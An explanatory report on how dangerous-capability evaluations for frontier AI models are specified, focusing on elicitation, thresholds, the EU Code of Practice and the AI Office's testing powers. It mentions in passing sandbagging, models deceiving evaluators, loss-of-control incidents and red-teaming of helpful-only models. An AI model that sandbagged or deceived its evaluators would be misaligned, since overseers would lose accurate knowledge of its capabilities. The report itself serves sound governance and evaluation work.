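# Who specifies dangerous-capability evaluations for frontier AI models

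## What is a dangerous-capability evaluation, and what has to be specified?

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Developers run these tests, usually before release, on frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest current level of capability. The results help developers decide how many safeguards a model needs and whether to release it. Several governments have set up institutes that also test models, and the European Union has made evaluation a legal duty for providers of the most advanced models, meaning the companies that develop them and place them on the market. There is no single agreed set of tests, so someone has to choose what each test contains, how it runs and what result counts as dangerous. The verdict can depend on those choices as much as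 on the model.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, from alignment evaluations, which measure its propensity to use its abilities harmfully. As a rule of thumb, the paper proposes treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it acts against its developer's intentions. "Extreme" here means harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

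Four risk areas matter most here, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, requires every signatory to assess them. The first is help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The second, cyber offence, covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks on computer systems. The third, loss of control, means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The fourth, harmful manipulation, is the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

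Testers use four main kinds of test:

- Question sets put written questions to the model, for example on virology, and a program or a second model usually marks the answers.
- Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal that takes many steps to reach, such as the 32-step attack on a corporate network in the AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*.
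- Red-teaming brings in experts who probe the model for dangerous abilities and try to break its safeguards.
- Human uplift studies compare people who do a task with the model's help to people who have only ordinary tools, such as internet search.

These differ in how much time and staff they need and in how strong their evidence is. Automated question sets can take only days, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, but they often give only a partial view of what a model can do. Realistic uplift studies come closer to measuring the real danger, but they take so many people and so much time that a developer may not be able to run one for every model. The UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), planned to use question sets first to identify where its experts should look.

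### The six choices

Specifying an evaluation means choosing the threat, the tasks, the model version, the elicitation, the scoring and the threshold.

The threat is an account of who might do what harm, and which part of the work the model would make easier. Developers usually write it with specialists in the field. If those specialists think novices can't make a biological weapon because they lack laboratory skill, the test should measure whether the model can get a novice through laboratory procedures. Testing whether a model helps someone build a weapon would require a different test from testing whether it helps someone steal one. Mistakes in defining the threat affect the rest of the evaluation, since a model may fail at the step being tested and still help an attacker with a step that nobody thought to test. Companies largely define the threat in-house. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier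 Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' published safety policies, found that OpenAI consults outside experts on its threat models, but that an internal group approves them and no third party validates them.

Test tasks stand in for the threat, because no tester can let a model carry out a real attack. In cyber security the usual stand-in is a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that such exercises capture only limited aspects of real attacks. Tasks must also be hard enough to tell models apart. Once most new models score near the top, the test is saturated and no longer does this. A model may also have met the tasks in its training data, in which case its score will overstate its ability. Keeping the questions or answers private reduces that risk.

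An evaluation has to specify which version of the model is tested, because the choice can change the result. Versions include earlier and later snapshots from training, models with different tools, and "helpful-only" models, which lack the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. A test of the public version partly measures those refusals, so a test of the helpful-only version comes closer to showing what an attacker could get after breaking the safeguards. Results can also differ between snapshots. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) note in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that AISI received two successive snapshots of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and that the newer one was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks from end to end. Some developers would like to test an early snapshot and then check that later changes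 stay within bounds, but the methods for this are not yet reliable.

Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists several techniques: improving the prompts, giving the model tools such as a command line, generating several answers and keeping the best, and using "scaffolds", programs that guide the model through a task in stages. Testers can also allow more attempts or train the model further (fine-tuning). Without elicitation, they may greatly underestimate what a skilled attacker could do with the model. They also have to guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

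How much the effort matters varies by field, and in cyber security it matters a lot. One setting is the budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported in March 2026 that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. An average run at the higher limit cost around $10, which almost any attacker could afford, although a full evaluation costs more because it needs many tasks and many repeats. The institute's later *More compute, more capability* found that with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% chance of completing cyber tasks that take a person about 2 hours, and that with 50 million they had the same chance on tasks that take about 14 hours. In contrast, McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget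 on a set of hard medical conversations from 16,000 tokens to 10 million and saw almost no change.

Using the same prompts and settings for every model can make a comparison misleading, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly, and the second model's low score is then little evidence of its ability. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, recommends always marking every model the same way. Under the guidance, how far to standardise the prompts and settings depends on whether the tester wants a like-for-like comparison or each model's best performance. Elicitation can also make scores too high if testers tune their prompts on the same questions that they later report, so the guidance tells them to keep a separate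 set for the final score.

Scoring turns what the model did into a number. A tester can give credit only for a finished attack, or for each stage completed. The tester can then report the average over all attempts, which describes typical performance, or "pass@k", which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds and so describes what a persistent user might eventually get. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any answer within a run was right; when they counted only the first or the last answer, the success rate fell on most of their tests.

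The threshold is the result at which a model counts as dangerous enough to need more safeguards or to be withheld. Companies tend to define it in words. OpenAI's "High" threshold refers to capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and its "Critical" threshold to capabilities that open a new kind of route. In a template from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, the unacceptable level for cyber offence is a model that can carry out attacks on its own with the sophistication and scale typical of a state, for no more than it would cost to hire people to do it. Descriptions like these don't set a test score, so someone still has to decide what score on which tasks would show that a model had reached the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum counts this among the most challenging parts of the work. One common approach in biology is to compare against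 human experts. If a novice using the model still performs well below an expert, the need for expertise is taken to remain a barrier.

### An invented example

Suppose a company tests a model twice on 40 cyber tasks, changing only one thing between the runs. The figures below are made up.

| Choice | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A criminal with basic skills breaks into company networks | Same |
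| Tasks | 40 practice break-ins | Same |
| Model version | Helpful-only | Same |
| Elicitation | One attempt per task | Ten attempts per task |
| Scoring | A task counts as solved if any permitted attempt succeeds | Same |
| Threshold | 50% of tasks solved | Same |
| Result | 10 of 40 (25%) | 22 of 40 (55%) |
| Verdict | Below the threshold | Above the threshold |

The model is the same in both runs, and so is the threshold. The choice of elicitation alone decides the verdict.

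If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A task that the model solves one time in ten therefore has a 10% chance of counting as solved in run A and about a 65% chance in run B. If 22 of the 40 tasks are like this, about 12 more of them will count as solved in run B than in run A, on average, which accounts for the whole jump from 10 to 22.

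Which run is more appropriate depends on the threat. Run B better describes a criminal who can practise unnoticed on his own copy of some software, because he gets as many attempts as he likes. Run A may be more accurate if the first failure sets off an alarm. So a threshold of 50% has no definite meaning until someone also fixes the number of attempts. Real evaluations involve the same choice. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records a case in which a developer reported CBRN results over five attempts.

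### Who writes, runs, judges and decides

Writing the test, running it, judging the result and deciding on release are four separate jobs, which one organisation can do alone or several can divide between them. People who talk about "independent testing" or companies "marking their own homework" often don't distinguish between these jobs.

The people who run an evaluation are often not the people who wrote it. The International Network addresses its guidance to outside evaluators who use tests that others wrote. Shared software makes this easier. Inspect, for instance, is an evaluation framework that runs tests and records results, but the user chooses the tests. An outside evaluator may therefore be wholly independent of a company and still use the company's tasks and threshold.

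Judging is a separate job because a score alone rarely settles whether a model has a dangerous capability. Anthropic tested a helpful-only version of its model Mythos 5.1 on running an online influence campaign, and the score fell within the range it associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. It then weighed that score against the limits of the test, which appeared saturated and relied on simulation. For the earlier Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded in June 2026 that the model could help with known chemical and biological weapons but did not cross the threshold for novel ones. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and another reader could reasonably have reached the opposite conclusion from the same evidence.

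The people who decide whether to release a model may have had no part in testing it. The Frontier Model Forum describes a practice within companies of separating those who assess a model from those who decide what to do with it, so that project pressures affect the assessors less. Government testers may have no say in release. The trade association techUK (2024) pointed out that the UK institute is not a regulator and that the developer still decides whether to release a system.

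Established risk management involves first setting the criteria for acceptable risk, then gathering evidence and comparing it with those criteria. But in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found no stable scientific consensus on how to apply this process to frontier AI. Because there is no established standard for the right tasks, number of attempts or threshold, it matters who has the authority to choose them.

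There are three main ways to assign that authority. The provider can specify the evaluation, which is broadly the approach of the EU's Code of Practice. In the invented case, the company would choose the 40 tasks, the number of attempts and the 50% line, and would have to justify them. Alternatively, a public body can set the same tasks, number of attempts and line for every company's model. Finally, a procedural standard can set rules for how companies design, run or report their evaluations without fixing their content. Such a standard might require a company to allow as many attempts as a real attacker would have, or to publish the results for both one attempt and ten.

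## How does the EU Code of Practice let providers choose their evaluations?

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The duty has applied since 2 August 2025 and includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Systemic risk here means a large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Code of Practice, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of computing work.

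EU law does not yet contain any agreed protocols, although Article 55 is worded as if they already existed and providers only had to follow them. The usual source would be a harmonised standard, a document in which a European standards body, at the Commission's request, turns a legal duty into technical specifications. According to the European Commission's page on standardisation, the harmonised standards now in preparation are for "high-risk AI systems", a separate category in the Act. Hallensleben (2025) made the same distinction in a presentation on the standards committee's work, which said that the committee's standards cover Articles 8 to 15, on high-risk systems, while the Code covers Articles 53 and 55, on general-purpose models.

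This gap dates from the drafting of the law. Article 40 of the EU AI Act (2024) requires the Commission to request standards for all of the high-risk requirements, but for the duties on general-purpose models only "as applicable". In July 2026, EU legislators amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which orders a further request for standards, again for high-risk systems, and leaves Article 55 unchanged.

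Under Article 55, providers can rely on the Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard comes out. The think tank interface points out in *The GPAI Code of Practice* that writing a standard can take years, whereas the Code took eleven months. Torchio and Goodgeri (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, likewise describe the Code as a help to companies while other bodies develop the technical standards. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting, and more than 1,400 people took part in the consultations. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025 and issued an opinion on 1 August that it meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, as CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reported.

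Following the Code gives a company less legal protection than following a harmonised standard would. Complying with a standard brings a "presumption of conformity", so an authority that thinks the company has broken the law has to prove it. The amending regulation of 2026 states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and bring no such presumption. The benefit of signing is mostly practical, since the Commission has said it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code. It has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, although models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

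### One model's path through the Code

Suppose the company from the invented example, with its 40 practice break-ins and 50% line, has signed the Code and wants to release its model in the EU. It has to follow the rules in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, who chaired the drafting groups.

The company first writes a Framework that describes how it assesses and manages systemic risks and decides which are acceptable. It must approve the Framework internally at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. The Framework must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest danger level its models have reached. These forecasts were on the agenda at the third meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories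 that the AI Office chairs, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*.

Next the company identifies the risks. It must include the four risk areas described earlier (listed in Appendix 1.4), so it can't drop cyber offence merely because it thinks its model is bad at hacking. It must also look for other risks, such as those to critical infrastructure, democratic processes or the environment.

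For each risk, the company then writes scenarios describing how the harm might come about. Measure 2.2 is one sentence long and requires the scenarios to be "appropriate", including in their number and level of detail. The company chooses a criminal with basic skills who breaks into company networks, but it could have chosen a well-funded team that attacks a power grid, or both. The choice affects later testing because the Code ties the effort that testers must put into elicitation to the attackers in the provider's own scenarios.

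Measure 3.2 requires the company to run "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" that suit the model and the risk, including some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. The company must use background research, such as literature reviews and expert interviews, to inform the design. The measure lists question sets, agent tasks, red-teaming, human uplift studies and several other methods only as examples. It does not require the company to test the model on break-ins, or specify whether to use 40 or 400 of them.

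Providers use the results to help estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. They may express the estimate as a probability distribution or as a verbal score such as "moderate".

The company judges the result against systemic risk tiers, which are levels of risk that it defines itself. Measure 4.1 requires the tiers to be measurable and to refer to what the model can do, and at least one must lie above the model's present level. For risks other than the four listed, the company can use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The word "measurable" should rule out a tier that consists only of a phrase like "significantly increases the risk", unless the company also explains how it would tell. But the company chooses the measure and the thresholds.

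The company must also leave a safety margin for things that could make the assessment too optimistic, such as weak elicitation, later improvements to the model or safeguards that attackers get round. The Code gives no size for the margin. If the company believed that a more determined tester could add ten percentage points to the score, it might lower its line from 50% to 40%. A model that solved 45% of the tasks would then be above the line only because of the margin.

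Reaching a tier does not in itself block a release. The Framework sets out the safeguards for each tier, and the company may release the model if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Otherwise, it must withhold the model, restrict it or add safeguards, and then reassess the risk. The company makes all of these judgements itself.

Finally, the company sends the AI Office a Model Report, which is due by the time the model goes on the market. Under Measure 7.3, the report must contain:

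- all evaluation results that are relevant to understanding the systemic risks
- a description of the tasks, the scoring, the elicitation and how the tests were run
- a comparison of the scores with human baselines, where there are any, and across model versions and settings
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and a larger number if the AI Office asks.

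The random samples are a useful check because a transcript may show that a model failed a practice break-in due to a software bug or because it refused to try, which the score alone would not reveal. But with only five samples, a fault that affects one attempt in ten has about a 59% chance (0.9^5) of appearing in none of them.

In the report, the company must also justify its view that the risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that view would no longer hold. If the company acts in good faith, the AI Office can let it deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, provided that the company immediately sends an interim version with this justification. The chapter does not require the company to wait for approval. The company normally has to update the reports on its most capable models every six months. The public may see much less, since the company has to publish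 summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

### What Appendix 3 requires

Appendix 3 sets the quality standard for evaluations in the full pre-release assessment. Lighter checks during development, such as automated tests at points the provider picks, don't have to meet it. The standard first requires scientific rigour, which it divides into three parts.

*Internal validity* means that a result is accurate within the test setting. A provider can show this with large enough samples, repeated runs under varied conditions, or steps to keep the test questions out of the training data. *External validity* means that the result is a reasonable guide to what the model would do outside the test. The company in the example might document how its practice networks differ from real ones, which have staff watching for intruders. *Reproducibility* means that other people could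 get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. A provider can show this through independent replication or by giving the AI Office enough of the data and code. The chapter's glossary gives these methods as examples, so a provider may use others.

The rules on elicitation are more exact. Testers must use techniques that reduce the risk of underestimating the model or being deceived by it, for instance through sandbagging. Their elicitation must at least match what the misusers in the scenario could manage, and it must also match how people will probably use the model, including any tools the provider plans to connect to it. In the invented example, the requirement to match misusers favours run B, with ten attempts per task, if the criminal can practise unnoticed. A very small token budget for cyber tasks would also be hard to defend, since almost any criminal could afford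 the larger budgets that the UK institute tried.

But how demanding the rule is depends on the scenario the provider writes. If the scenario describes a lone amateur, the provider only has to match a lone amateur. The AI Office could object that the scenario is not "appropriate", but it would then be arguing about a threat model, on which specialists often disagree, rather than about a number of attempts.

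Evaluation teams need both technical skill and knowledge of the field. The appendix suggests they can show this with a doctorate or equivalent experience, a published evaluation method, or three years of relevant work. Teams must also have enough computing power, engineering help to find bugs that lower the scores, and suitable access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The appendix gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate evaluation period for most risks and methods. Because this is an example, a provider could defend a shorter period for a simple test, and might need to allow much longer for an uplift study.

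On top of its own tests, the provider must have independent external evaluators test the model. The Code defines these as people or organisations that don't depend on the provider financially, operationally or through management, and that are free of its control when they draw conclusions. External evaluation isn't required if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one, or if the provider searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still failed to appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, the provider must count the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when it judges the risk.

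The provider selects the external evaluators and explains its choice in the Model Report. Evaluators must get enough time to design or adapt their tests, but they don't have to write new ones. An evaluator could rerun the provider's 40 tasks with the provider's scoring and still meet the requirement. That would catch mistakes in how the provider ran the test, but it would do less to show whether the provider had picked the wrong tasks.

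Another rule leaves more room for tests the provider did not choose, but it applies after release, when the model is already in use. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. The provider sets the criteria for applicants. It normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days, and it may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules.

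### The shorter route for similar models

Many of these duties no longer apply if a provider can show that a model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The provider makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk. If the model qualifies on one risk, the provider needs no external evaluators for that risk before or after release. If it qualifies on every risk, the provider also no longer has to update its report every six months.

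The provider first needs a "safe reference model". This can be a model that has been through the full assessment and whose report the AI Office has received, or one that was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025. The provider must know the reference model in detail. For another company's model, this means having access to all the information a full assessment would need, including the model's parameters. There must also be no other reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

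The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The provider foresees no materially different risk scenario.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant "light-weight benchmarks", apart from a negligible margin of error or a minor gain that adds no material risk.
- No known difference in design, abilities or safeguards would materially increase the risk.

This makes practical sense because a company that releases a smaller, cheaper version of a model it has already tested would learn little from a second uplift study. The benchmark comparison is the weak point because the provider picks the benchmarks. If the benchmarks are nearly saturated, two models can both score 98% even though one is far more capable at harder tasks. The Code partly guards against this by requiring state-of-the-art benchmarks. Although models from before July 2025 never had to pass the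 Code's assessment, the Code also lets them serve as references. That concession matters less over time because the leading models of late 2026 are much more capable than those of early 2025, so providers could not honestly claim that they match.

If a reference model later loses its safe status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

### What "state of the art" means, and who decides

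How much choice providers have depends largely on the phrase "state of the art", which the Code applies to evaluations, elicitation, risk modelling and even light-weight benchmarks. The glossary defines it as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice is whatever the providers of the most advanced models accept as the best way available at the time to assess and reduce systemic risks.

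The Code's definition of "state of the art" sets a moving standard that starts from what the regulated companies accept. If the leading providers all came to allow ten attempts per cyber task, ten would become best practice, and the state of the art would have to be something better. A provider can't keep using a method from 2025 just because it was good enough then. But the Code doesn't list state-of-the-art evaluations or name a body to keep such a list. A signatory must be ready to justify its choice of method if the AI Office asks. To reject that justification, the AI Office would need to know which methods are at the forefront, which takes technical staff and perhaps tests of its own.

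The table sorts the six choices in a specification by how much the Code settles.

| Choice | Fixed by the Code | Constrained | Left to the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Four risks that every signatory must assess | Scenarios must be "appropriate" | Who the attacker is; how many scenarios, and how detailed |
| Tasks | Some open-ended testing | State of the art; valid; suited to the model and the risk | Which tasks, how many and who writes them |
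| Model version | No single version | Testers need suitable access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | Which snapshots to test and when |
| Elicitation | No set budget or number of attempts | Must match the misusers in the scenario and the expected use | Prompts, tools, attempts and token budget |
| Scoring | The provider must report how it scored the test | Samples large enough to support the result | Partial credit; average or best of several attempts |
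| Threshold | Measurable tiers for the four risks, at least one of them not yet reached | A safety margin and a written justification | Where each tier begins and how large the margin is |

The Code sets the broad subject of the tests and requires providers to report them. It constrains elicitation fairly tightly but gives providers much more freedom over the tasks, the scoring and where to set the threshold, any of which can determine an evaluation's conclusion.

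### Is this a "standardised protocol"?

One argument for leaving so much to providers is that the science is unsettled. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the Code's recitals that finding the most effective methods "remains an evolving challenge", and they want providers to improve on existing methods. If a company can show equal or better safety by more efficient means, they regard this as an advance that others might adopt. Ziosi and colleagues found a lack of scientific consensus, which gives some support to leaving the methods open. If the drafters had written a list of cyber tasks into the Code in July 2025, the best models might well have solved nearly all of them by now, and the Commission's planned reviews, "at least every two years", might come too late to replace them.

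Flexibility also leaves the choice to the provider, which knows the most about the model, including which tools it plans to connect, which abilities appeared in training and which prompts bring out the best performance. The chapter's chairs and vice-chairs wrote in a statement when the Code came out that they expected the chapter to cover only about 5 to 15 companies. With so few, the AI Office could in principle read every report closely and question each choice. The drafters also asked the Office to publish continuing guidance on how to comply, which could gradually narrow the choices without a new Code.

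A legal argument also supports the Code. Article 55 requires protocols that are "standardised" and reflect "the state of the art". These requirements are in tension, because a protocol that stays the same long enough to become a standard may fall behind the research. One way to reconcile them is to standardise how providers design and report their tests. On that reading, Appendix 3 is the protocol, because it requires every signatory to show validity, match the abilities of likely misusers, use qualified teams and report in the same detail.

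The opposing case is that people usually call a test standardised when everyone takes it under the same conditions, so that scores are comparable, and the Code does not produce such tests. Suppose a second company tests the same model as the first, but on 100 different tasks, with one attempt each and a threshold of 70%. Both companies might satisfy the Code and reach opposite verdicts, and nobody could tell from their reports which was right. The glossary mentions "technical model evaluation standards" only as one of several ways a provider might show that its results are reproducible. Article 55 also requires standardised "tools", but the chapter doesn't name any.

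Vague rules are also a problem for providers, because a provider that picks a test in good faith can't be certain that the AI Office will accept it. In *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, the law firm Paul, Weiss wrote that the final Code had dropped much of the earlier detail on what risk assessment frameworks should contain and relied more on general principles. The firm suggested that the Commission might be hoping the market would reach a consensus, and found that "for now there is a lack of clarity".

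A signatory may use the Code to demonstrate compliance, because Article 55 expressly allows this and the Commission has found the Code adequate. Whether the Code also supplies the standardised protocols that Article 55 describes is a separate question, and the case that it does is weak. Appendix 3 sets common rules for making and reporting evaluations, but it doesn't contain a protocol for testing a model for cyber offence, for example. The Commission's opinion doesn't settle the question for good, since the final interpretation of EU law belongs to the Court of Justice.

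The legislators seem to have expected a shortfall of this kind, since they allowed providers to rely on a code only until a harmonised standard appears. But the standards now being prepared cover high-risk systems, so this temporary arrangement has no clear end. Article 56 of the EU AI Act also lets the Commission adopt binding common rules for carrying out the duties in Articles 53 and 55 if the AI Office finds a code inadequate. Those rules could in principle specify evaluations in much more detail than the Code does. The Commission has endorsed the Code, so it currently has no grounds to use this power, but it must keep monitoring whether the Code achieves its aims.

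### Who has signed, and what the others must do

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which governs dangerous-capability evaluations. The number of signatories is a poor measure of how many models go through the process described above, because the chapter covers only the most advanced models and many of the 21 are small or specialised firms. In July 2026, shortly before the Commission's power to fine took effect, OpenAI set out how its safety work lines up with the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

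Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list of signatories. Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign (Khayat, *AI Act*). Its absence has since become more important. Constantin reported in October 2026 that Meta considers its Muse Wonder model a match for ChatGPT and Claude (*Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*).

A company that stays outside the Code must still obey Article 55 if it places a model with systemic risk on the EU market. It must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The Act does not explain what would be adequate. In its *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), ALLAI mentions gap analyses (comparisons of a company's practices with the legal requirements), independent evaluations and extensive documentation. It expects non-signatories to face closer scrutiny and more paperwork. Digital Watch's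 *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* reports that lawyers at William Fry think the Code leaves key questions unanswered.

In theory, a non-signatory has even more freedom over its tests, since Appendix 3 doesn't bind it. It could propose a shorter evaluation or do without outside testers. In practice it may have less freedom, because officials will probably compare any alternative with the Code. As interface observes, the Code shows how the Commission is likely to interpret the Act. A non-signatory must also meet the Act's requirement for "standardised protocols" directly. There is no harmonised standard to point to, so its easiest defence may be that it did much the same as the companies that signed.

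## What can the European AI Office test for itself?

The AI Office has to judge the evaluations that companies report to it, but those reports give it limited information. If a company reports that its model solved 25% of a set of cyber tasks, officials can't tell from that figure how the model would have done with better prompts or harder tasks. Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the Office to run its own tests on the model.

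Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether its provider is complying with the Act, but only if the information it has already requested from the provider is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, and here the article doesn't require it to suspect a breach or request documents first. In both cases, it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

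The Office usually opens a risk investigation after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel, although it can act without one. The Commission appoints the panel's 60 independent experts for renewable two-year terms. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald among the members. Both chaired drafting groups for the Code, so they helped leave the choice of tests to providers, and as panel members they can now help prompt the Office to run its own. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which people had lost control of models. It also discussed how far people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones.

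The Commission can appoint outside experts, from the panel or elsewhere, to carry out an evaluation. Before asking for access to the model, the Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. A formal request must include its legal basis, the reasons for it, a deadline and the fines for refusing. Fines under the Act's rules for general-purpose models can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

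Christoph explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) that evaluation is the second of three steps. The Office can first demand documents under Article 91. After an evaluation, it can use Article 93 to require changes, ranging from better safeguards to withdrawing the model from the market.

### Access, experts and interim measures

Article 92 lists only source code, APIs (the interfaces through which other programs use a model) and "further appropriate technical means and tools" as means of access. The Commission supplied the details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which has been in force since 10 August 2026.

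Under the regulation, access may extend to the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour) and to the infrastructure that hosts the model. Testers may also be able to inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and the wording does not rule out more.

Access to a model's weights could make a large difference to elicitation, because evaluators can then fine-tune the model to stop it refusing dangerous requests. The Commission may also set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, which would help with agent tasks that use tens of millions of tokens per attempt. Providers must ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. In principle, the Office could elicit a model's abilities at least as thoroughly as the company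 that built it.

The Commission may also require the provider to disable logging of the testers' activity, as far as needed to protect the evaluation. Otherwise the provider could read the test questions as they arrived, and the questions might end up in the training data of its next model.

When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether they have carried out evaluations for the Commission before. It must also consider their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. None of these factors automatically rules an expert out. A strict ban on recent contracts would be hard to apply because the Code requires providers to bring in external evaluators, so the organisations that know frontier models best will often have worked for a provider. Christoph describes the pool of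 qualified independent evaluators as already thin.

The Commission can choose experts through an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement or directly from the scientific panel. The provider may object to an expert, but the Commission may dismiss the expert on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. Under the Code, by contrast, the provider selects its own external evaluators.

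The regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission also needs a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach on first examination. A high score on one of the Office's own tests would therefore not be enough without signs that the provider had broken the Act, for example by running an evaluation that fell short of the state of the art.

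### The tests the Commission is buying

The AI Office also needs evaluations to run on the models it can access. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for a contract worth €9,080,000, divided into six lots, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Four lots match the risks that every signatory of the Code must assess: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The fifth covers "sociotechnical" risks, and the sixth pays for software, cloud infrastructure and a method for running agent tasks. A forum post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, gives the budgets for the first four as €1.8 million, €2 million, €1.8 million and €1.2 million, which leaves about €2.3 million for the other two.

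The contractors for the five risk lots have broadly similar tasks, although the scope varies. The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, asks for:

- workshops with the AI Office that produce a risk model, scenarios and corresponding thresholds
- new evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission"
- the inclusion of existing public evaluations in the same framework
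- a reference procedure and a reporting template for assessing risk with these tests
- red-teaming, uplift studies and other complex evaluations on request
- regular briefings on new models, incidents and elicitation techniques.

This list covers nearly all of the six choices that make up a specification, including the scenarios, tasks and thresholds that the Code leaves largely to the provider. The thresholds stand out most because neither the Act nor the Code contains any for dangerous capabilities.

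FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, leads the CBRN lot. According to its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), it will supply the Office with threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models for three years. Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on risk modelling. Three subcontractors, GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp, will help with threat models, expertise on CBRN weapons and test engineering.

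For the biological part, SecureBio (2026) plans to start with tests it already has, such as its Virology Capabilities Test, and to write new ones for threats that existing tests miss. It will also compare models to human experts, which should help the Office decide what a score means. SecureBio earlier won a contract for biological evaluations from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so the US and EU tests may be closely related.

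The consultancy Technopolis Group is working on the sociotechnical lot with partners including the Dutch research organisation TNO and the non-profit Algorithm Audit. The project runs from January 2026 to the end of 2028, and its products include a "technical compliance toolkit". Technopolis previously helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice.

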